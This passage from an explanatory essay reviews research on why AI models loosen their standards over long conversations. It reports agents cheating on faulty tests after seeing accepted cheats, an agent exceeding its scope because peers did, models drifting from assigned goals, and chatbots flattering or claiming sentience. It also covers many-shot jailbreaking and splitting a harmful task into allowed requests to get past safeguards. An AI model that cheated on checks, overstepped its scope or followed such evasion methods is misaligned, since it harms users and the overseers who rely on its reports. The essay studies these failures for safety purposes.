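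The setting mattered much more than the number of turns. When Rodríguez and colleagues asked the models to carry out harmful requests with tools instead of answering in prose, refusal rates fell for all eight models, by 16 to 84 percentage points.

Their explanation of that drop is useful for the second test, because they found a way to tell whether the models' standard had moved or the models had overlooked the harm. They found patterns in the models' internal activity that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and these patterns were still there when the models had tools. But when the signal of harm was equally strong, the models refused less often with tools than without, especially if that signal was weaker. With tools, it therefore took a stronger signal of harm to trigger a refusal.

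The setting, not the conversation's history, moved the threshold here, but researchers could take the same measurement at the start and end of an escalating conversation. If the signal of harm faded, the model would be failing to detect the departure, whereas if the signal held and the model stopped refusing, its standard would have moved.

### Where current models stand

The models in Li and colleagues' comparisons above, and all of Ha and colleagues' models, date from 2024 or earlier. Their success rates are now out of date, but the question of what caused them is still relevant.

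Developers now routinely test for gradual escalation. In its July 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found multi-turn behavior in line with that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic published another card in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In its multi-turn tests, a simulated user gradually tries to steer the model toward a harmful outcome. The results were generally in line with those of the previous model, Mythos 5.

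Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Fable 5 on single harmful requests. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of the context, it gave a harmless response 94.67 percent of the time, compared with 96.94 percent for Fable 5. With the prompt that Anthropic uses in its consumer app, Fable 5.1's rate was 99.53 percent. Small differences like these matter more when someone can ask repeatedly. Over ten independent tries, the chance of at least one harmful response is at most 42 percent at the 94.67 percent rate and at most 5 percent at the 99.53 percent rate. The app's safety instructions also improved the multi-turn results.

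Part of the decline came from replies in which the model refused the explicit request but then gave practical detail about something close to it. Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and many of the replies discouraged the behavior. Still, they show that a model can move from refusing a request toward fulfilling it within a single reply, without further pressure from the user.

The successor, version 5.2, came out in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on its system card, Zvi Mowshowitz noted some decline on the harmlessness measures but found most rates still very high.

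Some improvements since early 2026 seem to have been large. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's April card, reports that appropriate responses in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 64 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 94 percent for Mythos Preview. Outside testers have also found recent models hard to manipulate. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in conversations covering 200 queries, half of which were harmful and half of which also had legitimate uses. The attacker got useful information on two queries, both from the half with legitimate uses.

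Infosecurity Magazine reported in 2026 that Cisco researchers had tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, xAI and others, and found that none was completely safe in multi-turn conversations. That is a demanding standard, because a model fails it after one successful attack.

Results like these show developers whether a model withstands escalation, as intended, but are less useful for identifying why it fails. A simulated user who escalates over many turns takes smaller steps but also makes more attempts and adds more text, so any of the three could cause a failure.

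The clearest recent case fits the explanation in which judgement does not shift. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known software flaws, and they reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of these, they split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without revealing the overall goal to the model. When a request did state the goal, the safeguards blocked it. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four succeeded only with help from a second, weaker model.

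An AI reviewer in that position could have approved every piece correctly, and a stricter standard for each piece would have caught the harm only by also blocking legitimate work. Li and colleagues point out that only a monitor that can connect the pieces, sometimes across separate sessions, can detect this kind of harm. A reviewer that forgets everything between requests would have no precedents to follow, but it also couldn't notice the requests' combined effect.

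## How accepted examples become the new standard

An AI reviewer's weights don't change between reviews, so a precedent can affect its verdicts only through its context. In-context learning makes this possible. A model that sees a few English words paired with their French translations will usually translate the next English word without being told to. A list of approved exceptions may similarly lead a reviewer to approve another.

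### The transcript as evidence

Models first learn to predict how a document continues. It helps to work out who is writing it, because a careful engineer and a careless one would finish the same memo differently. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that talking to an AI assistant is still largely like talking to a character whose lines the model is predicting. They focus mainly on training, and predict that training a model to give a reply will make it more like the sort of character who would say it. They also report that examples in the context often seem to shift a model's character through the same internal patterns that training does.

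On this view, a transcript full of approvals is evidence about what kind of reviewer is speaking. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each piece of evidence:

odds after the examples = odds before × likelihood ratio of example 1 × likelihood ratio of example 2 × …

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the example if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

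Suppose there are only two kinds of reviewer. A strict one approves an untested change 10 percent of the time, and a lax one 80 percent of the time. An approval is then eight times as likely to come from a lax reviewer, so each approval in the transcript multiplies the odds of "lax" by eight. Suppose also that safety training has set the starting odds at 1 to 1,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

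| Approvals in the transcript | Odds of "lax" | Probability of "lax" | Chance of approving the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 8 to 1,000 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 2 | 64 to 1,000 | 6% | 14% |
| 3 | 512 to 1,000 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 to 1 | 80% | 66% |
| 5 | 33 to 1 | 97% | 78% |

The first two approvals hardly change the chance of another approval, but the next two raise it from 14 to 66 percent. A lax reviewer refuses 20 percent of the time and a strict one 90 percent, so each refusal multiplies the odds that the reviewer is lax by two ninths. Changing one of the five approvals to a refusal lowers the chance of a sixth approval from 78 to 43 percent. The third test is meant to detect this kind of dependence.

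In this account, the order of the verdicts makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Gradual escalation therefore has no effect of its own, but starting small could still help by getting some approvals into the transcript and avoiding early refusals. Even a strict reviewer might approve an untested spelling correction, so that approval is only weak evidence of laxness. Approving an untested payment change would be much stronger evidence, but a strict reviewer will rarely do it. An experimenter who writes the transcript can skip the small steps and start with the worst case.

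Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the general version of this calculation. For two kinds of speaker and *n* examples that all point the same way, it reduces to the sum behind the last column of the table:

(1 × 0.8ⁿ⁺¹ + 1,000 × 0.1ⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 × 0.8ⁿ + 1,000 × 0.1ⁿ)

They fitted their formula to seven models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for a power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve. They do not claim to have shown that models are Bayesian, since formulas with no Bayesian basis fit about as well. The formula describes how outputs change as examples accumulate, but the models may not compute anything like it internally.

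### How fast examples add up

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that several 2023 models, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, gave answers their safety training should have prevented once the context held enough examples of an assistant giving such answers.

They tracked the negative log-likelihood of the forbidden answer, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a certain answer and about 4.6 for an answer with a 1 percent chance. Its average fell with the number of examples, *n*, according to a power law:

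negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the examples take effect, and K is a floor that remains however many examples there are. When K is zero, the points form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and α is its slope.

Harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, follow the same pattern. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the forbidden answers come from ordinary in-context learning. That makes the problem hard to fix, because learning from examples is also a large part of what makes models useful. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples.

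The next table shows three illustrative curves for a single yes-or-no answer, with K at zero. The numbers are again invented.

| Examples | C = 6, α = 0.5 | Higher starting level: C = 12, α = 0.5 | Shallower slope: C = 6, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.25% | 1.4% |
| 16 | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| 64 | 47% | 22% | 12% |
| 256 | 69% | 47% | 22% |

Doubling C makes the forbidden answer about 400 times less likely after one example, which would look like a large improvement in a test with short prompts. But four times as many examples are enough to make that answer as likely as before. A shallower slope makes the model look no safer at the start, but much less likely to give the forbidden answer after a long history.

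### What safety training changed

In experiments by Anil and colleagues, safety training mostly made models more resistant at the start, without changing the rate at which their resistance fell as bad examples accumulated. This held for standard training and for targeted training that taught models to reply harmlessly after up to ten bad examples. A reviewer trained this way would rarely approve the first request for an exception, but each precedent would still influence the reviewer as much as before.

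With 205 examples of deception in the prompt, the model gave the forbidden answer 61 percent of the time. Adding some examples of refusals before them reduced this only to 54 percent, whereas adding a written reminder of the rule before and after them reduced it to 2 percent.

Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions. The training lowered the prior probability of unsafe behavior, but the model still behaved unsafely when given enough examples.

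A later experiment suggests that the slope can change too. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 conversations, some of which showed an assistant breaking off a long run of bad replies. On a test in which the examples insulted the user, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer made an insult more likely. The slope also flattened on three other tests, though on one it was still −0.011. The trained model almost always replied appropriately after 48 bad examples, and it could still learn harmless patterns from examples. The training conversations contained up to 65 bad examples, compared with at most ten in the earlier work, which may be why the results differ. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only one small model with a short context, so their result does not show that developers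 of larger models have changed the slope.

### Slow evidence, sudden change

In the reviewer example above, each approval counted in full. Real models seem to discount later examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the logarithm of the odds as

log odds = b + γ × N^(1−β)

Here b is the log of the starting odds, γ is the weight of the first example, N is the number of examples and β is the discount. (They write β as α, but it is not the α of the power law.) The model's behavior tips over when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

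N* = (−b ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ (1−β))

With the reviewer's numbers, b is −6.9 and γ is 2.08. The tipping point comes at 3.3 approvals without a discount, as in the first table, and at 11 with a discount of 0.5. If safety training also makes the starting odds ten times lower, it comes at about 20.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questionnaires after seeing up to 128 examples of answers from a character such as a narcissist. On data the researchers had held back, the formula's predictions for Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual behavior. The researchers also pushed models toward a character directly, by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity. In the formula, this changes the starting odds, and the tipping points moved about as far as the formula predicted.

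If a reviewer behaves like this, its history can look reassuring until shortly before its verdicts change. An auditor who checked it after five approvals and again after eight might find almost no change and conclude that precedent did not affect it. However, the formula describes averages over many runs, and every example in these experiments pointed the same way, unlike a real review history, which includes refusals.

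None of these histories had to escalate to have an effect. Anil and colleagues put their examples in random order, so the worst example was as likely to come first as last. Their results show that earlier examples influence later responses, but they don't measure the effect of gradual escalation. Experiments that varied the order of examples found mixed evidence for that effect.

The model extended the pattern to a new category of wrongdoing when the examples came from many categories, but not when they all came from one. This makes sense if the model infers what kind of person is speaking, because someone who makes every kind of exception probably has no rules, while a person who makes only one kind may be strict about everything else.

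### Examples to follow and examples to read

Adding examples also adds text, including harmful text. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of this added text from the effect of precedent by keeping the harmful text the same and changing how it appeared. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, many of them on unrelated subjects. The share of harmful or reckless answers stayed below 1 percent when the advice appeared as documents to consult, and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as earlier replies for the model to continue.

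Safe advice of matching length, given with an instruction to continue in the same style, produced no harmful answers, so length was not the cause. Reading harmful text was not enough either, because the model also had to treat the bad conduct in it as conduct to continue.

Even a real history of bad replies did not always lead a model to produce more of them. In a separate experiment, Gemini and Grok 4.1 gave harmful answers at most 4.8 percent of the time when earlier turns contained bad advice but nobody asked them to continue in the same way. When someone did ask, Gemini's rate rose by about 45 percentage points. Gemini's results were similar whether the bad advice came from the assistant or from a software tool. Grok followed the assistant's example 19 to 35 percent of the time, but followed the tool's less than 2 percent of the time.

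Three other models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, showed no effect. On Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples, then weakened as refusals became more common. The power law predicts the opposite. The effect may have weakened because a long enough run of bad examples starts to look like an attack.

### Accepted cheats in teams of agents

NASA's engineers formed their standard as a group, and the closest parallel comes from groups of AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents pick up cheating from each other, each with its design and predictions recorded in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and later ones added four other OpenAI models and Claude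 Opus 5.5.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test, for instance by making its program return the wrong answer that the test required.

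Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code from the previous round. An automatic check marked each submission in the record as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the cheats came from live teammates. A problem that makes one copy of a model likely to cheat will make the other copies likely to cheat too, regardless of what they read. Other experiments avoid this by planting the cheats.

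| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first precedent had the largest effect, measured in odds. One accepted cheat multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of cheating by about 62, and the next two together multiplied them by only about 2.6. Vaughan also gave the first acceptance a special role, but NASA then took years to accept more and more damage. Vaid's agents went straight to the full violation, so these experiments showed no gradual escalation.

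### Acceptance or exposure

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns that the cheat works, that a teammate did it, and that the system allowed it. Vaid tested which of these mattered by showing agents the same cheat and changing only the information recorded about it.

The odds of cheating were 22 times higher when the record marked the cheat as accepted than when it marked the cheat as rejected, as accepted but later reversed by an audit, or with no verdict. The promise of acceptance also led some agents to cheat without an example. Of 68 agents working alone who were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

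But seeing the example also mattered. After the notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, 68 percent of agents still cheated, down from 96 percent. In another experiment, 81 of 84 agents cheated when they could see the full record, and 74 of 84 cheated when Vaid removed the labels but kept the sentence explaining how acceptance worked.

The clearest evidence that agents cheat more after seeing others cheat comes from 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, but no label showed whether a submission had been accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Among the remaining agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. Cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.

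This may be partly because the agents learned a way to pass, which no honest program could do. Seeing failure alone also had some effect. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

Acceptance made the biggest difference when somebody objected. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test and restated the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if it had already been accepted. Boisjoly's warning about the O-rings also came after years of formal acceptances.

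Rejecting cheats did surprisingly little to keep other agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat (34 percent) also cheated. That is five times the rate of agents working alone, though below the 44 percent rate among agents who had read only that passing code is accepted. Rejection may therefore have reduced cheating, but it did not eliminate the effect of seeing the cheat.

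### Whether the agents knew

The reviewer in that experiment was GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the agents doing the work. The model recognized the cheats almost every time when asked to judge them, but often cheated when asked to write the code. The agents therefore probably did not simply overlook the violation, but the result doesn't show whether they thought the rule still applied.

Some judges apparently thought the rule had been relaxed. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable," much like NASA citing its review for mission 41-C. If the written reasons are the real ones, that would satisfy the fourth test, that the judge does not regard itself as breaking the rule. Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the internal signal that appears when someone tells it that cheating is permitted. On a scale where working alone scores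 0 and explicit permission scores 1, a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the label may have added little.

Other agents know they are exceeding their scope. Redwood Research quotes one involved in a real cyberattack, which noted that the action was outside its intended scope but went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it." That agent fails the fourth test. Real incidents also may not show contagion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents may have found each other's messages only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

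### How long the new standard lasts

The fifth test is whether the new standard persists and spreads. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record both times.

The effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and the rates were then 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, where nothing was labeled as accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The looser standard seems to have depended on the original conversation.

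A lowered standard can pass from one agent to another through the accepted work itself. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained some agents in a way that led them to cheat, then showed their passing code to other models. The examples came from different tasks, so the models had no answer to copy. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 52 percent of tasks after three examples and 85 percent after ten. GPT-5.5 cheated less than 1 percent of the time.

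The ranking of models depends on the setting. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model tested was susceptible. Hu and colleagues found that a cheat generally spread further when it resembled ordinary testing code than when it looked out of place.

Hu and colleagues then formed chains in which each agent saw only the passing code of the agent before it, and the original cheater was no longer present. On hard tasks, several models kept cheating. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common along the chain, and the code included more frequent and more persuasive justifications for it. On the full set of tasks, where honest solutions were easier to find, they gradually replaced the cheats.

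## How instructions and trained character weaken over long conversations

A model can move away from its rules even when nobody shows it a bad example or asks for anything worse. Drift is an uninstructed change in behavior over a long interaction. For example, a rule may lose influence over a week of unrelated chat, which is one of the competing explanations for Friday's approval.

### How a rule loses its share of attention

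In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long chatbots keep following their system prompts. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as one to answer in French and one to sound joyful. They then went back to each round, swapped in a test question, and used a program to check whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen, apparently by picking up the pattern in that copy's messages.

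The likeliest cause is the way models read. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it gives every earlier token a weight and combines their information in proportion, a process called attention. The weights always add up to 1, so every new token competes with the rule. If the rule has *s* tokens, the other text has *n*, and each rule token gets *w* times the weight of an ordinary one, then

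rule's share of attention = (w × s) ÷ (w × s + n)

The table shows the share for a rule of 200 tokens. (The numbers are invented.)

| Other tokens in the context | Rule tokens weighted equally | Rule tokens weighted ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 20% | 71% |
| 4,800 | 4% | 29% |
| 19,800 | 1% | 9% |
| 99,800 | 0.2% | 2% |

Extra weight delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Recent messages usually have a further advantage, because the next reply has to answer them.

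In the smaller Llama 2 7B, Li, Liu and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. Simple dilution would have lowered it with every token, whoever wrote it. Their explanation is that a model's own words stay close to what the context already contains, while the other speaker's words add something new. If that is right, a reviewer's adherence to a rule would weaken faster from reading an agent's long messages than from writing long verdicts.

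These measurements show only that attention and obedience declined together. The researchers also found that increasing attention to the system prompt made the model's adherence to instructions more stable. This is some evidence for their explanation, but extra attention might strengthen a rule regardless of why it had weakened.

Later research has found the same decline in other models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Robinette and colleagues in which models of several designs followed instructions less as conversations grew longer. It also cites a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues in which models gradually stopped following constraints that users had set and returned to their default responses. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the idea that a model without a human partner settles into whatever character its training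 reinforced most.

A reviewer that goes back to its default can become more lax or stricter, depending on which instruction it forgot. It would approve more if it forgot an unusually strict rule, and less if it forgot a special exemption.

### The Assistant Axis

The default character, a helpful and harmless assistant, can also weaken. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program and its partners, looked for this character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

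The researchers had each model answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and leviathan. They averaged the model's internal activity for each role into a vector, a list of numbers that can represent a direction, and then looked for the directions in which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as consultant and evaluator, with the default assistant close to the consultant end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activity minus the average for all the roles. In Qwen and Llama, "reviewer" was one of the five roles nearest the assistant's end, so a model reviewing someone's work starts in one of the roles closest to its trained character.

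Next, they measured how far models moved along the axis in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed near the assistant's end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

The latest user message predicted much of a reply's position on the axis, accounting for 53 to 77 percent of the variation. It predicted little of the change since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and less on where the model was before. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and repeatedly gave unethical advice. After the user asked for enough ordinary explanations, its activity returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. NASA's standard did not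 recover like that after a few uneventful launches. (User messages do depend on the conversation so far, however, so history can still act through them.)

The further a model had moved from the assistant's end by its first reply, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the next question, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But distance alone doesn't determine how harmful the answers are, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant and the demon gave more harmful answers.

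To test whether holding a model in place would help, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis and corrected the model's activity whenever it fell below it:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the axis, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the minimum position. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v to raise the position to 5. It leaves positions above 5 unchanged.

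This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. However, the prompts in that test told the model to adopt a harmful persona, so the figure does not measure protection against slow drift. The evidence for long conversations comes only from case studies. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama, which eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same messages with the limit in place, Llama recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time or reasoned at length before answering.

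### Whether drift keeps growing

If attention to a rule keeps shrinking, behavior might be expected to keep getting worse. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off instead. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to possible next tokens with those assigned by GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for a model that remembered the user's goal. The size of the difference, D, is zero if the two sets of probabilities match. They then fitted a line to how D changed from one turn to the next:

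change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, a large gap tends to shrink, and D settles where the change is zero, at −a ÷ b. For example, with a = 10 and b = −0.5, a gap that starts at 0 grows to 10, then 15, then 17.5, and approaches 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated settling level was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7. Reminders also lowered the gap for the other two models, though in some cases it grew again afterwards.

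The runs lasted only eight to ten turns, too few to distinguish a plateau from a slow climb, and even a stable gap may be large. Fitting a line like this to a short series also tends to produce a negative b even when nothing is pulling the gap back. More seriously, GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the model under test, so if both shifted in the same direction, D would not show it.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer interactions, using 57 real coding sessions donated by users. They copied sessions at various points and asked the model in each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. Models typically answer that they have no preferences in a fresh session, but after hours of coding, some answered "Python." For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length.

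In a session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like behavior than they did after filler. The drop was often present at the earliest point measured and did not steadily increase. It also often persisted after compaction, in which a system replaces older parts of the context with a summary. However, the contexts were only about 30,000 characters long, so late copies may not have contained much more history than early ones.

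Filler of the same length did not have this effect, so length alone cannot explain it. A particular history of decisions cannot explain it either, since shuffled and unrelated sessions had about as much effect as the original. The effect seems to depend on having any real coding work in the context. Admitting to a fondness for Python is harmless, and a change of tone is weak evidence about whether a reviewer would start approving untested code. However, some models also began to break simple output rules, such as an instruction to return only one command.

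### Agents that take over a drifting task

An agent can drift from its goal as well as its tone. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) uses a simulation in which an agent manages a stock portfolio. Its system prompt tells it to maximize profit, while stakeholder messages and news reports press it to reduce emissions instead. Drift is 0 if the agent has all its money in profitable stocks, 1 if it has all of it in low-emission stocks, and 0.5 if it has split the money evenly.

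GPT-4o-mini drifted within 30 steps. The newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed practically no drift over the same period. Arike and colleagues had earlier found drift in several older models in the same simulation, and attributed it mainly to the models copying patterns in the context.

The newer models did much worse when they inherited the history of a model that had already drifted. The researchers let GPT-4o-mini run for 30 steps and then gave its history to another model for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started without that history, generally moved further from the goal after taking over. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to maximizing profit.

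This experiment comes closer to the third test than any other research on drift, because the goal and the kind of pressure stayed the same while the record of earlier decisions changed. It also resembles what happened at NASA, where new people took over the posts and kept accepting what their predecessors had accepted. But some of the models that failed had identified the right goal. In a related experiment, where the goal was supposed to change partway through, several models put new money into the right stocks but never sold the ones they already held. A reviewer that behaved this way might enforce the rule on every new change but leave last week's bad approvals in place.

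In another version, the same model worked toward profit for 15 steps before the researchers edited its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasoned first usually switched to the new goal. When models kept pursuing profit, the history outweighed a rule that was still in the context and had just changed. Fading attention to an old instruction cannot fully explain this result.

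A model's general tendency to follow system prompts did not predict how well it would resist the influence of an inherited history. When a user directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the most easily led by an inherited history. The effect of inherited history was quite different in a second simulation, about prioritizing emergency room patients, so these findings may not carry over to a reviewer.

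### A formula for sudden shifts

Not all change is gradual. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, two physicists at George Washington University, propose a formula for when a model will tip from acceptable to unacceptable output. They represent the conversation so far by a vector C, typical acceptable output by B and typical unacceptable output by D. Multiplying two vectors gives a number that is larger when they point the same way, and the quantity to watch is

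x = C·(D − B)

If x is positive, the conversation is closer to the unacceptable side and the model goes wrong at once. If x is negative, it starts well, but it may still tip after some number of acceptable phrases, n*:

n* = [C·(D − B) ÷ B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

If B = (1, 0), D = (1.5, 1) and C = (1, −2), then x starts at −1.5. Each acceptable phrase raises it by B·(D − B), which is 0.5, so the model tips after three phrases. (The exponential factor equals 1 in this example.) If acceptable phrases lower x instead, the model never tips. A model could therefore start producing bad output without any push from the user, provided that its good answers resemble the bad ones closely enough.

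The direct evidence is thin. Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, none a modern chatbot, using three questions such as whether the Earth is flat. It correctly predicted whether the model would go wrong immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases, while guessing would get about half right. They did not test the formula on the ten commercial chatbots they discuss, but argue that other people's published results for those chatbots follow the patterns it predicts. Someone also has to know in advance what going wrong would look like to choose the phrases that define B and D. The method has trouble with negation too, because "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is not flat" contain nearly the same words.

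Their analysis of real conversations, which is more useful here, covers 207,443 chatbot messages to 19 people who reported psychological harm. The strongest predictor of an undesirable reply was the share of earlier content that was undesirable (odds ratio 4.7). An undesirable user message just beforehand also predicted one (odds ratio 2.7), but the length of the conversation so far had an odds ratio of 1.04, indistinguishable from no effect.

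So in these logs, a conversation's content predicted bad replies, but its length did not. Johnson and Huo take this as confirmation of their model, and it would also fit the account of precedent in which examples add up. But nobody varied the history experimentally. Some conversations may have been about subjects that drew bad replies throughout, in which case earlier bad replies would predict later ones without causing them. It is also risky to compare the odds ratios with each other, because their sizes depend on each predictor's units.

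### Conversations with real users

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 391,562 messages from the 19 users whose logs Johnson and Huo later used. A model labeled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21 percent of their messages. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations.

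Moore and colleagues point out that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, or people may keep talking because the chatbot has declared its love. They found that romantic messages tended to be followed by much longer conversations, which supports the second explanation. That explanation would also account for why long conversations can contain more of these messages even though length doesn't predict them once earlier content is taken into account. All 19 logs came from people who had been harmed, so they can be used to study what such conversations look like but not to estimate how common they are.

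Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using a third model to play users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the ordinary chat interface, both versions suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. ChatGPT-4o suggested it most often around turn 4, then less and less. ChatGPT-5 suggested it infrequently at first, then more often until almost the end, which is better for a user who is getting worse.

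The same model also behaved differently depending on how and when the researchers accessed it. ChatGPT-4o suggested help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API, the connection that software developers and most tests use. Through the API, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good in August 2025, and roughly the reverse in October. The exact figures are uncertain because each version had only 14 conversations, but drift measured through the API one summer may not match what users experience that autumn.

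Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also tested newer models on real users' messages in *Eudaimonia*, looking for behavior such as flattery, claims to have feelings and offers to replace human company. From a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, they picked 229 in which the first reply showed no such behavior but a later one, within five turns, did. They had 16 models write their own replies at each point. Grok 4.7, the best of them, broke at least one of the study's requirements in 39 percent of these conversations, compared with 32 percent of single opening messages in the main test.

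Because the researchers chose conversations that had already gone wrong, these results show that late failures happen but not how often. Huang and colleagues note that each conversation also gave a model several chances to fail, so the higher rate may not mean that its behavior got worse. The changes in ranking are harder to explain by the number of chances. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place on opening messages to 11th on the longer conversations, and Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to 14th, mainly because both used more flattery and more humanlike speech. After the first reply, behavior evidently worsens more in some models than in others.

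### When models refuse more

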